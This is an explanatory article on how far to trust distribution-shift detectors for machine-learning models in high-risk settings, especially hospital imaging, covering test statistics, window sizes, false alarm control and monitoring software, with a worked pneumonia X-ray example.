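# How far to trust distribution-shift detectors in high-risk machine learning

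## What shift detectors are and what they report

A distribution-shift detector is a statistical tool that compares the data a deployed machine-learning model receives with the data its developers used to build or validate it. It raises an alarm when the two differ by more than chance would readily explain. This difference is called a distribution shift. Detectors matter because a model whose inputs have changed usually keeps producing answers in the normal format and at the normal speed, with nothing to show when they are worse.

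Ordinary software often stops when its input is wrong. A function that expects a date and receives a name throws an error. A trained model has no comparable check on meaning. An image classifier returns a probability for an image from an unfamiliar scanner just as it does for any other. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) says that such systems "tend to fail silently". The *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues) describes a hospital model that predicted deaths in intensive care from laboratory tests and vital signs. It suddenly lost accuracy when the data-management software changed to a different product. The new software recorded identical measurements in a subtly different way, which broke the relationships the model relied on.

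A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is making errors. In *On The Reliability Of Machine Learning Applications In Manufacturing Environments*, Jourdan, Sen and colleagues (2021) trained several common types of model to identify gases from sensor readings. They trained the models on the first 10 months of a 36-month recording and tested them on the remaining 26. Accuracy fell strongly for every type as the sensors aged and conditions changed. For most types, the stated confidence also stopped matching the share of answers that were right.

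Medical imaging has many losses of this kind. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested pneumonia networks on chest X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied the training images. Performance was significantly worse in three of five comparisons. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing). The network trained on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York scored 0.802 on new images from there and 0.717 on images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms in which 81% lost accuracy on outside data, nearly a quarter of them by 0.1 AUC or more.

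A hospital could find such losses by comparing predictions with true outcomes, but the outcomes often arrive late or require an expert's time. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, warn that significant harm may have occurred before clinicians notice a decline. They also cite a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. A detector gives an earlier signal, using data the hospital already has that day. The signal is a reason to investigate, but its strength as evidence depends on the detector.

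For setting up a detector, a use is high-risk if a wrong output can seriously harm a person, perhaps before anyone has checked it. An example is a model that misses a case of pneumonia. This definition is separate from the legal categories of the same name. Most field evidence on detectors comes from hospitals and may not apply to other high-risk fields.

### Three kinds of shift

Write $x$ for an input and $y$ for its label, the true outcome. Pairs of inputs and labels follow some joint distribution, which factors in two ways:

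$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x) = p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor moves.

*Covariate shift* is a change in the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, while the relation of outcome to input, $p(y\mid x)$, stays the same. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) mentions an urban hospital that acquires primary care practices in a rural area. This changes the mix of patients, and it is covariate shift if patients with the same findings still have the same risk.

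*Label shift* is a change in how common each outcome is, $p(y)$, while the distribution of inputs for each outcome, $p(x\mid y)$, stays the same. Dolin and colleagues give the example of seasonal influenza. More patients have it in winter, but patients with influenza look the same as they do in summer.

*Concept shift*, which many papers call concept drift, is a change in $p(y\mid x)$, so the same input is now associated with different outcome probabilities. In April 2020, the University of Michigan Hospital had to switch off a sepsis-alerting model from Epic Systems, a supplier of health-record software, because of spurious alerts. Finlayson and colleagues explain that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that alerts from the same model jumped across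 four health systems even though patient numbers had fallen.

Real changes rarely fit just one of these categories, and some of the overlap follows from the mathematics. Suppose a certain shadow appears on the X-rays of 60% of patients with pneumonia and 6% of patients without it. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with the shadow has it with probability 0.06/(0.06 + 0.054), or about 53%. If the prevalence rises to 30%, that probability rises to 81%. The shadow is still as common as before within each group, so this is label shift, but $p(y\mid x)$ has changed too. $p(x)$ has also changed, because the shadow now appears on 22% of images instead of 11%. A detector that examines only images may well raise an alarm, but the alarm alone is not enough to identify the kind of shift.

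Definitions of shift also vary between papers. Most define covariate shift as above, but *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* drops the requirement that $p(y\mid x)$ stay fixed, because an unmeasured factor may influence both inputs and outcome. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) distinguishes five kinds of shift. It treats an image as an imperfect measurement of the patient's anatomy, which lets it separate population shift, in which the patients and their anatomy differ, from acquisition shift, in which a different scanner or imaging protocol changes the pixels but not the anatomy.

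Under any of these schemes, a detector that relies on unlabelled inputs alone cannot find a change that affects only the labels, however much data it has. For example, if doctors adopt a new definition of a disease while the patients and the scanners stay the same, the inputs will not reflect the change.

### A pneumonia classifier and its scanners

Suppose a hospital runs a classifier that processes 200 chest X-rays a day and marks each as pneumonia or clear. Ten per cent of patients have pneumonia, so about 20 of the day's images show it. The classifier is right 90% of the time on reference data, and at that rate it makes about 20 errors a day. Labels arrive three weeks later, after doctors have settled the diagnoses. By then the classifier has processed 4,200 images before anyone can score the first day's results.

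Then the share of images from portable scanners rises from 5% to 30%, from 10 images a day to 60.

The numbers are made up, but the mechanism is realistic. Staff normally bring a portable X-ray machine to patients too ill or unstable to travel to the radiology department. *Enhance Portable Radiograph for Fast and High Accurate COVID-19 Monitoring* notes that the American College of Radiology made portable imaging the preferred method for suspected coronavirus patients. The images also differ: fixed equipment lets the operator optimise exposure time and the distance of the X-ray tube, according to *Deep Convolutional Approaches for the Analysis of COVID-19 Using Chest X-Ray Images*, and a portable machine offers less control.

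The jump to 30% could mean several things. The hospital may have bought more portable machines and used them on the same patients as before, in which case only the look of the images has changed. Or sicker patients may have arrived, raising the rate of pneumonia above 10%. A less obvious possibility is that the network relies on a shortcut. Zech and colleagues warn that a network could learn that portable images are more likely to show pneumonia and raise its estimate for any image that looks portable. This works while staff use portable scanners mainly on the very ill, but it produces false positives once they use them on everybody. The hospital does not know which explanation is right until the labels arrive.

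### What a test result means

The *reference data* are the sample that represents normal conditions. The *monitoring window* is the batch of recent inputs that the detector tests together, such as Tuesday's 200 X-rays. The detector usually works on a *representation* of each image, which is a set of numbers computed from it. These numbers may be raw pixel values, the internal features of a neural network, or the classifier's output probabilities.

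A detector's output depends heavily on its reference data. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) distinguishes comparisons between sites from comparisons over time at one site, and a detector for a deployed model normally needs the comparison over time. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH images. A sensitive detector that used another hospital's images as its reference would probably fire every day from the start, and the staff would learn nothing new from it.

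The *null hypothesis* is the claim that the detector tries to reject, usually that reference data and window come from the same distribution. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a difference at least as large as the one observed. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, calculated it by shuffling. They took 200 reference X-rays and 200 from the window, and computed one number for how far apart the two groups lay. They then pooled all 400 and split them at random into two groups of 200, and repeated the split 999 times. If nothing has changed, "old" and "new" are arbitrary names and a random split should often give a distance as large as the real one. With $b$ the number of random splits that did so,

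$$\text{p-value} = \frac{1+b}{1+999}$$

If no random split matches the real distance, the p-value is 0.001, the smallest this procedure can give. If 49 splits do, it is 0.05.

With enough images, a trivial difference in brightness will produce a tiny p-value, so the p-value does not measure the size of the shift. Nor does a p-value of 0.001 mean that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that no shift occurred.

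The detector fires when the p-value falls below a level chosen in advance, often 0.05. That level sets the *false alarm rate*, which is how often the detector fires when no shift has occurred. At 0.05, it fires on about one unchanged window in twenty. This rate depends on the test's assumptions, including that the images in each sample are independent. Ten X-rays of the same patient in one window are unlikely to be independent.

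*Power* is the probability that the detector fires when a given shift has occurred. It depends on the size of the shift and falls as the window gets smaller. The same detector may almost always catch a rise in portable images from 5% to 30% but almost always miss a rise from 5% to 7%. When power is low, a failure to detect a change is hard to interpret. Zech and colleagues tested their NIH-trained network at a third site, in Indiana, and found no significant loss of performance, with an AUC of 0.725 against 0.750 on NIH images. But only 39 of the 3,807 Indiana images showed pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval for the Indiana AUC ran from 0.644 to 0.807. That range is compatible with no drop and with a drop of about 0.1. The researchers say that the small sample may have hidden a real decline.

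### Four kinds of tool

People use the word "monitoring" for tools that need different data and return different things.

Batch detectors test whether a whole window of data differs from the reference data. They need no labels and return a p-value or a distance. They do not classify individual patients, and Rabanser and colleagues state that their framework cannot decide whether any given sample lies inside or outside the original distribution. On the X-ray ward, such a detector might report that Tuesday's images differ from the reference images without identifying which ones are responsible.

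Label-free estimators try to predict a model's accuracy on new data from unlabelled inputs and outputs. As a proxy for accuracy, they may use the model's confidence or how often several models disagree about the same input. Related methods don't estimate accuracy and only raise an alarm when it seems to have dropped. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a disagreement-based monitor of this kind that, under stated assumptions, raises an alarm for shifts that damage performance and not for others. This result depends heavily on the assumptions. Badea and colleagues point out that a shift can change either the proxy or the errors without changing the other.

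Monitors that use labels compare predictions with true outcomes. Dolin and colleagues write their null hypothesis as

$$H_0: M_{t_0} - M_{t_1} \le \tau$$

where $M_{t_0}$ and $M_{t_1}$ are performance before and after deployment and $\tau$ is the largest drop the user will tolerate. They want clinical considerations to set that tolerance. If the X-ray hospital allows 5 percentage points, the test asks whether accuracy has fallen below 85%. This is the most direct evidence of lost performance, and in the example the hospital must either wait weeks for it or pay experts to label a sample sooner.

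The remaining tools examine single images or subgroups within the window. Single-input detectors, which most papers call out-of-distribution detectors, score each image for how unlike the training data it is. A simple version flags images for which the classifier's highest class probability is low. Subgroup tools search for kinds of patient or image on which the model does badly, and they usually need labels. Overall accuracy can easily hide such groups. Suppose the classifier is right on 70% of portable images and 91% of the rest. When portable images make up 5% of the total, overall accuracy is about 90%. When they make up 30%, it falls to about 85%, although the classifier has not become worse on either type of image.

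### Three questions an output may answer

Badea and colleagues distinguish between detectable shifts, shifts relevant to the model's task, and harmful shifts. Readers can ask about all three when interpreting any detector's output.

| Question | What the tool compares | Labels | A positive answer in the X-ray example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the data change? | Inputs, or features computed from them | Not needed | Image features differ because 60 images a day are portable, up from 10 |
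| Did the change reach the model's outputs? | Predicted probabilities or decisions | Not needed | The classifier marks 32 images a day as pneumonia, up from 20 |
| Did performance get worse? | A named performance measure, against a tolerance | Needed, unless an estimate based on assumptions will do | Accuracy falls from 90% to below 85% |

The same batch detector can address either of the questions that need no labels, depending on the representation it runs on. It tests whether the images changed when it runs on pixels, and whether the classifier now behaves differently when it runs on output probabilities. An answer to one question does not settle the others, since a visible change in the images may not affect the network's outputs, and those outputs may stay the same while the true diagnoses change.

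A shift is *harmful* when it worsens a named performance measure beyond a stated tolerance, and *benign* when it does not. A claim that a shift is harmful or benign has to state both the measure and the tolerance. The pneumonia classifier shows why the choice of measure matters. At a prevalence of 10%, a program that marked every X-ray as clear would also be right 90% of the time, but it would miss all 20 of the day's pneumonias. A hospital that tracked only accuracy could not distinguish this program from the classifier, so it would also need to track sensitivity, the share of true pneumonias that the classifier finds.

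## How a batch detector works and how much shift it can see

To set up a batch detector, a hospital must choose the reference data, the size of the monitoring window, the representation and a two-sample test, which checks whether two samples come from the same distribution. If the test runs on many features separately, the hospital also needs a rule for combining the results into one alarm. Each choice makes some shifts easy to detect and others nearly impossible.

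### Choosing the reference data

For the X-ray hospital, good reference data would be several thousand of its own images from a period when later diagnoses confirmed the classifier's usual 90% accuracy. None of these images should have been used to train the classifier. A network is usually more confident on images it was trained on, so its outputs on new images would look different even without a shift. Rabanser and colleagues fitted their representations on training data and ran their tests on separate images.

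The hospital also has to sample the reference data and the window in the same way. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. For one test, they compared the first 10,000 rows of a reference table with the first 20,000 rows of each later batch. The test raised an alarm on every batch, including those with no injected change. Two identifier columns always differed between the samples by about 0.20 on the test's scale, while the injected change measured only about 0.06. The researchers have not established whether the identifiers or the uneven sampling caused the failure. A hospital can guard against both problems by leaving patient and scan numbers out of the test and drawing both samples with the same procedure.

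If the reference data cover only the summer, the first winter will look like a shift. A moving reference, such as the previous month, adapts to the seasons, but it also adapts to gradual harmful shifts. For example, if the share of portable images rises by one percentage point a month, no month differs much from the one before. A fixed reference is the safer main choice for a high-risk use because it always compares new data with the conditions in which the hospital validated the classifier.

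Shuffling old records to imitate normal conditions can also mislead. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), thresholds set on shuffled data gave false alarm rates of 68% to 99% on two data streams in their original time order, partly because neighbouring records resemble each other and partly because the streams really did drift. The detectors used labels, but any test that relies on shuffling has the same problem when records depend on their neighbours.

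### From an image to a few numbers

An X-ray of 512 by 512 pixels contains 262,144 numbers, and two-sample tests tend to lose power as each input contains more numbers. Most detectors therefore compress each image first. Rabanser and colleagues compared several compression methods. Principal components analysis finds the combinations of pixels that vary most. A random projection mixes the pixels with random weights. An autoencoder uses one network to compress an image into a short code and a second to rebuild the image from that code. In their experiments, each of these methods reduced an image to 32 numbers.

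Compression discards information, and the test cannot detect a shift confined to the discarded part. Rabanser and colleagues concede that anyone can construct such a shift, but they suspect that it is very rare unless someone is attacking the system. Lowering image resolution also discards information and can make a shift harder to detect. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) tested detectors on photographs of the retina. With 100 test images, their best detector found a drop in image quality 81% of the time at 512 by 512 pixels and 45% of the time at 96 by 96.

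The monitored classifier can also supply the representation. Its softmax outputs are the probabilities it assigns to each class, and the hospital has them already. They have some theoretical support in the case of label shift. Let $\pi$ be the prevalence of pneumonia, $s$ the classifier's sensitivity, and $f$ the share of clear images that it marks by mistake. Then

$$\text{share of images marked} = s\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)$$

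Under label shift, $s$ and $f$ stay fixed, so any change in prevalence changes the share of marked images unless $s = f$, which would make the classifier useless. If $s$ is 50% and $f$ is 5.6%, the classifier marks about 20 of the day's 200 images at a prevalence of 10% and about 38 at 30%.

If a new scanner also changes $s$ and $f$, the guarantee no longer holds. The classifier might flag more healthy patients as sick and miss more sick ones, and the two changes could cancel in the total number flagged. With two classes, the softmax outputs give only one independent number per image, so changes can easily cancel.

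### Testing one feature at a time

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, or KS test, compares one feature at a time. For a value $z$, let $F_{\text{ref}}(z)$ be the share of reference images whose feature is at or below $z$, and $F_{\text{win}}(z)$ the same share in the window. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two over all values of $z$:

$$Z = \sup_z \left|F_{\text{ref}}(z) - F_{\text{win}}(z)\right|$$

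With $n$ reference images and $m$ images in the window, the p-value falls below 0.05 when $Z$ exceeds roughly $1.36\sqrt{1/n + 1/m}$. If the reference set and the window each have 200 images, this threshold is 0.136.

On the day when portable images rise from 5% to 30%, a feature that perfectly separates portable from fixed scanners has a gap of 0.25, so the test fires. The classifier marked 20 images a day before the change and marks 32 now, so its pneumonia probability is below the cut-off for 90% of reference images and 84% of the window, a gap of 0.06. If the gap is no larger at any other value, the same test run on this probability will probably not fire.

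A detector with many features runs many tests, and each is another chance of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction compensates by letting the detector fire only if the smallest p-value is below $\alpha/K$, where $K$ is the number of features and $\alpha$ is the overall level. With 32 features and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is 0.0016, and the gap needed to set off the alarm rises from 0.136 to about 0.19. With 262,144 raw pixels, the gap rises to about 0.28, so a pixel that perfectly separated portable from fixed scanners would no longer set off the alarm.

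If each feature's p-value is calculated from 999 shuffles, it can't be smaller than 0.001. A detector that applies a Bonferroni correction at the 0.05 level can then never detect a shift when it tests more than 50 features.

When the representation is the classifier's final decision, the detector can use a chi-squared test. It compares the observed counts $O$ in each category with the counts $E$ expected if both samples had the same mix:

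$$X^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E}$$

With 20 marked images out of 200 in the reference data and 32 out of 200 in the window, $X^2$ is 3.2. This is below 3.84, the limit for a p-value of 0.05, so the detector doesn't fire. With the same window but 2,000 reference images, of which 200 were marked, $X^2$ is 6.9 and the detector fires. Enlarging the reference data is an easy way to gain power, because the hospital doesn't have to wait for those images.

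Testing features one by one can also miss changes in how the features relate to each other. Suppose that bright images used to have high contrast and now have low contrast, while the overall distributions of brightness and contrast stay the same. A KS test on either feature alone will not detect this change. Pullu and colleagues ran KS tests with Bonferroni correction on five families of artificial data streams in which only the relation between inputs and class changed. The tests missed every change in two of the families, while tests that combined the features found them all. However, the class label was one of the tested columns, and a hospital that is still waiting for its diagnoses cannot include it.

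### Testing all the features together

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares whole sets of features. It starts from a kernel, a function that scores how similar two images are. Rabanser and colleagues used

$$\kappa(x,\tilde{x}) = e^{-\lVert x-\tilde{x}\rVert^2/\sigma}$$

which is 1 for identical images and approaches 0 as they grow apart. They set $\sigma$, which controls how fast the similarity fades, to the median distance between points in the pooled sample. For reference images $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and window images $x'_1,\dots,x'_m$, the estimate is

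$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2-n}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\kappa(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{m^2-m}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\kappa(x'_i,x'_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\kappa(x_i,x'_j)$$

The first two terms are the average similarity within each sample, and the last subtracts twice the average similarity between the samples. If both samples come from the same distribution, images resemble those in the other sample as much as those in their own, so the result is close to zero. A permutation test, the shuffling procedure described earlier, converts this result into a p-value.

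MMD can detect changes in how features occur together, but its result depends on the kernel. The kernel makes all images look alike if $\sigma$ is far too large and all look different if it is far too small. MMD also takes a lot of computation because it compares every pair of images. Two samples of 200 images contain 79,800 pairs, and two samples of 10,000 contain about 200 million. Rabanser and colleagues stopped at 1,000 window images for this reason.

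Pullu and colleagues used an approximation whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of rows. It flagged 80% of batches with a strong injected change and about 3% of batches with none. It flagged no batches when the injected change altered fewer than 0.6% of the labels. They ran each scenario only once, and the false alarm rate includes some batches that they also used to set the threshold.

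A *domain classifier* replaces the fixed formula with a trained model. The detector splits both samples in half, trains a network on the first halves to tell reference images from window images, and tests it on the second halves. If nothing has changed, the network can do no better than chance, and the number of correct predictions follows a binomial distribution with probability 0.5. On 200 held-out images, 113 correct predictions are enough to reject chance performance at the 0.05 level.

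In the X-ray example, the best rule is to label every portable image "window" and every other image "reference". This rule correctly labels 30% of the window images and 95% of the reference images, which is 62.5% overall, or about 125 out of 200. But the network has to learn the rule from 100 images of each kind, and only about five of the reference images are portable. With very small samples, the method has almost no chance of detecting the shift, since it must label 15 of 20 held-out images correctly.

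A domain classifier can pick up any difference, including a change in the text stamped on the image margin. It also ranks images by how confidently it assigns them to the window, which can help a hospital decide which to label first.

### Detection rates in the 2019 experiments

Rabanser and colleagues presented the standard early comparison of these methods in 2019. They used two sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of ten kinds of object). They altered the test data by adding noise, by rotating, moving and enlarging images, by removing images of one class to create a label shift, and by making small adversarial changes designed to fool a classifier. Most alterations came in three strengths and affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. The researchers repeated each test on five random splits of the data, at a significance level of 0.05.

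The table gives the percentage of simulated shifts that each method detected, by the number of images in the window.

| Representation and test | 10 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs, KS with Bonferroni | 19 | 47 | 51 | 70 | 79 |
| Raw pixels, KS with Bonferroni | 3 | 36 | 41 | 54 | 72 |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 20 | 43 | 45 | 61 | not run |
| Classifier's final decisions, chi-squared | 3 | 22 | 22 | 46 | 57 |
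| Domain classifier, binomial | 1 | 21 | 28 | 51 | 67 |

Softmax outputs worked best overall, even for shifts that violated the label-shift assumption behind them. Reducing those outputs to predicted classes lost much of the benefit. The domain classifier did badly with 100 images or fewer but partly caught up with larger samples.

These percentages are averages over a particular mix of shifts, so the chance of catching a given shift can be well above or below 51%. With 200 images, the softmax method detected 83% of large shifts, 42% of medium ones and 18% of small ones. With 10,000 images, it detected every large shift but only 54% of small ones. With 200 images, it detected 28% of shifts when 10% of the images had been altered, and 70% when all had been. Shifts that removed images from one class were especially hard to detect. The method caught 7% of them with 200 images and 70% with 10,000,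 so a hospital's detector may miss modest changes in how common a disease is.

Pullu and colleagues repeated part of this work in 2026, without the softmax method. Their detection rates for KS tests on raw pixels, KS tests on random projections and MMD differed from the originals by 0.03 to 0.05 on average. The original rates are therefore reproducible for those methods, but they come from tests on digits and small photographs.

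Two of the original results concern real but harmless differences. Researchers generally treat MNIST's standard division into training and test images as random, but the detector reported a shift between them. Many of the images that the domain classifier scored as most unusual were sixes, and the training sixes leaned slightly further to the right than the test sixes. A KS test on the sixes gave a p-value of $2.7 \times 10^{-10}$, far below the Bonferroni threshold of $6.3 \times 10^{-5}$. The study's check on labelled examples indicated that the difference was harmless.

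The other case used COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects from many angles. The reference images showed the objects from 0 to 175 degrees, and the window showed them from 180 to 355 degrees. The detector found a clear shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer. When the researchers shuffled the angles together, the detector correctly reported no shift. In both this case and the previous one, the detector was right that the data had shifted, but switching off the classifier in response would not have helped.

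### A different ranking on retinal images

Koch and colleagues reached a different ranking on medical images. They used 130,486 retinal photographs from a screening programme for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, and a network that graded the disease. They compared a domain classifier, a version of MMD with a trained kernel, and KS tests on the grading network's softmax outputs. Most of their simulated shifts increased the share of a subgroup already present in the reference data, such as patients with other eye diseases, so no single image in such a window looks abnormal.

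The domain classifier did best overall. With 500 images from each side for training and 500 for testing, it detected every shift towards lower image quality and every shift towards patients with other diseases. KS tests on softmax outputs did as well on the disease shifts, probably because the other diseases affected the network's grades, but did worse on most other shifts. When the window contained only women, the domain classifier was the only method that detected the shift, and it needed 30,000 training images to reach a detection rate of 79%. False alarm rates stayed near the intended 5%.

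This result conflicts with the earlier one less than it seems to. The domain classifier in the retinal study had hundreds or thousands of training images from the new conditions, in addition to the test images. Rabanser and colleagues had to take both training and test images from the same small window. At 200 X-rays a day, it takes five days to collect 500 images for training and 500 for testing, and 150 days to collect 30,000. A hospital could reasonably start running KS tests on softmax outputs on the first day and add a domain classifier once it has enough images.

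The quality of the domain classifier also matters. With 1,000 training images and 500 test images, a large network detected every shift in image quality, while a small network with four convolutional layers detected 18%. The simulated shifts were also severe, since the window usually contained only one subgroup. When Koch and colleagues made the change in image quality milder, all the methods detected it less often.

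### What the software adds to the result

Many users will run these tests through a software package, and its settings can change the result. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested two open-source packages, Alibi-Detect and NannyML, on aerial images. They trained three networks to recognise scene types in one collection and applied them to two others, AID and UCMerced. Accuracy fell for all three. The smallest network, ResNet-18, dropped from 97.5% to 88.2% on AID and from 98.2% to 84.4% on UCMerced. The strongest, ViT-B/16, fell from 97.9% to 93.3% and from 98.8% to 91.5%.

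The detectors worked on features taken just before each network's final layer, in windows of 16, 32 and 64 images. Larger windows generally raised the detection rate, but the size of the gain depended on the test. For ResNet-18 on UCMerced, the Cramér-von Mises test in Alibi-Detect, which is related to the KS test but adds up the gaps over all values, had a high detection rate even at 16 images. The Hellinger distance in NannyML, which compares histograms, had a low detection rate in small windows, which rose with window size. The same detector behaved differently with another network or another target collection, so a detection rate measured on one model is poor evidence for another.

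Every image in these shifted windows came from a new collection, which makes the shift easier to detect than in a ward where a quarter of the images change. The main results also include no false alarm rate for the window tests, so a high detection rate could partly reflect a detector that raises alarms too easily.

*Open-Source Drift Detection Tools in Action* (Müller, Abdelaal and Stjelja, 2024) compared both packages with a third, Evidently AI, on sensor data from buildings. In one dataset, a room's ventilation had switched from constant to variable operation. Carbon dioxide and temperature readings changed, while occupancy stayed about the same. The KS test in Evidently AI and Alibi-Detect flagged carbon dioxide and temperature but not occupancy. The KS test in NannyML flagged each changed variable in only 20% of the periods it examined, which the researchers counted as a miss.

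The packages used the same name for different tests. Evidently AI and Alibi-Detect compared all the new data with all the reference data and reported a shift when the p-value was below 0.05. NannyML divided the new data into ten periods by default and reported a shift when a period's KS statistic was more than three standard deviations from the statistic's mean on the reference data. For more than 10,000 records, it used an approximate version of the statistic.

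The contrast was sharper for heating data from a Finnish university building, where average consumption had risen from 106.5 to 111.7 kilowatt-hours. The first two packages gave a p-value of about $10^{-35}$, while NannyML flagged no period. Both results may be reasonable, because a 5% rise is easy to detect with years of hourly readings but may be small compared with the normal difference between summer and winter.

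The default rule for combining results can hide a shift as well. Evidently AI flagged a whole dataset only when more than half of its variables had changed. If a hospital's model used 40 laboratory values and one important test switched to a new unit, that rule would miss the change, but a Bonferroni rule would probably detect it. None of the three packages helped users choose their reference data. The comparison covers only two datasets and software from 2024, so a hospital should check the current defaults of any package it installs.

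### Choosing the window

A larger window can reveal a smaller shift but takes longer to fill. We can quantify this tradeoff with the KS limit, assuming 5,000 reference X-rays, one tested feature and a significance level of 0.05.

| Images in window | Time to fill at 200 a day | Smallest gap that sets off the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 hours | 0.19 |
| 200 | 1 day | 0.10 |
| 1,400 | 7 days | 0.04 |
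| 4,200 | 21 days | 0.03 |

The detector will often miss a true gap exactly at the limit because of random variation, so the hospital needs some margin. A rise in the share of portable images from 5% to 30% creates a gap of up to 0.25, which is clear within a day. A rise from 5% to 7% creates a gap of at most 0.02, which is still below the limit after three weeks. By then the first labels have arrived, so a detector that needs no labels has lost much of its advantage.

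Large windows also dilute sudden changes. Suppose the hospital tests the latest seven days together, and the share of portable images jumps to 30% on the last day. The share for the whole week is then only 8.6%, a gap of 0.036, which the weekly test will probably miss. A one-day window contains the full gap of 0.25, but it may raise an alarm every Sunday if weekend patients differ from the rest. Similarly, all of Pullu and colleagues' tests spiked on one batch, and they attributed the spike to the daily pattern of customer traffic. A window of whole weeks averages out such cycles.

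Very small windows can make some measures useless. The population stability index, for example, is a popular measure that compares the shares of data falling into a set of bins. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), it gave false alarms on nearly all of 30 days when it had fewer than about 200 samples.

A high-risk use may justify two windows, a daily one for sudden failures and a weekly or monthly one for slow changes, although each extra test adds false alarms that the threshold has to allow for. Before relying on either window, the hospital can measure its power on old data by repeatedly drawing windows from past X-rays, raising the share of portable images to 10%, 20% or 30%, and counting how often the detector fires. Repeating this with the share left at 5% gives the false alarm rate. If the detector catches the smallest shift that worries the doctors in only half of the trials,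 the hospital needs a larger window, a better representation or earlier labels.

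## Setting an alarm threshold for continuous monitoring

A false alarm rate of 5% applies to each test, so a hospital that tests every day can expect about 18 false alarms a year. The chance of a 30-day month without one is only 21%.

Testing several features makes this worse. Suppose a detector tests 14 independent features separately every day and fires when any p-value is below 0.05. If nothing has changed, each test stays silent with probability 0.95, so the probability of at least one false alarm that day is

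$$1 - 0.95^{14} \approx 0.51$$

The detector therefore gives a false alarm on about 15 days in 30. The Bonferroni correction lowers the level for each test to 0.05/14, or about 0.0036, which reduces the expected number of false-alarm days to at most 1.5 in 30. It also somewhat reduces the tests' power. With 5,000 reference X-rays and 200 in the window, the gap needed to set off a KS test rises from 0.10 to 0.13.

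The 51% figure assumes that the features are independent. If all 14 carried the same information, their false alarms would coincide on 5% of days, and the correction would be stricter than necessary. The upper limit of 1.5 days holds either way, as long as each test is valid.

Dividing the significance level by the number of features doesn't correct for testing every day, so the hospital still gets up to 18 false alarms a year. If it will tolerate only one, it must lower the daily level to 1/365 and the level for each feature to about 0.0002. A feature then triggers an alarm only if its gap is at least about 0.15. The jump in portable images to 30% remains easy to detect because it produces a gap of up to 0.25, but the detector will usually miss a rise to 17%. A permutation test also needs more than 5,000 shuffles to reach such a low level.

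Checking early also adds false alarms. Ackerman, Raz and colleagues (2021) point out in *Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers* that a traditional test keeps its guarantee only if the user fixes the sample size in advance and does not examine the data before then. Staff who check the p-value after 50, 100, 150 and 200 images, and react the first time it falls below 0.05, give the detector four chances to raise a false alarm. For a simple test of an average, this raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 13%.

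### The population stability index

Many monitoring systems use a fixed threshold on a distance instead of a p-value. The most common one in banking is the population stability index. For a feature with $B$ bins, where bin $i$ holds a share $p_i$ of the reference data and $q_i$ of the window, it is

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{B} (q_i - p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The index is zero when the shares are identical. With two bins, one for portable scanners and one for fixed scanners, the index is 0.52 if the share of portable images rises from 5% to 30%, and 0.007 if it rises from 5% to 7%.

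*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the usual thresholds for the population stability index to a 1994 book on credit scoring. A value below 0.10 means no action is necessary, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value may mean the model needs rebuilding. Some monitoring tools use a single threshold of 0.2. None of these thresholds depends on the sample size, although small samples produce a sizeable index by chance alone.

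We can calculate how large that chance value is. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, give the approximate distribution of the index when no shift has occurred. For $N$ reference records and $M$ records in the window, it is a chi-squared distribution with $B-1$ degrees of freedom, multiplied by $1/N + 1/M$. A chi-squared variable has a mean equal to its degrees of freedom, so

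$$E[\text{PSI}] \approx (B-1)\left(\frac{1}{N}+\frac{1}{M}\right)$$

With ten bins, a window of 50 observations and a large reference set, an unchanged feature has an average population stability index of about 0.18, close to the 0.2 threshold.

Karasan and Hekimoğlu tested the approximation on 10,000 simulated pairs of samples and report an average of 0.0183, compared with a predicted 0.0180. Their stated size of 500 records per sample is probably a mistake, because the formula gives 0.036 for 500 records and 0.018 for 1,000. Potgieter and colleagues also describe a chi-squared limit for when the reference shares are fixed.

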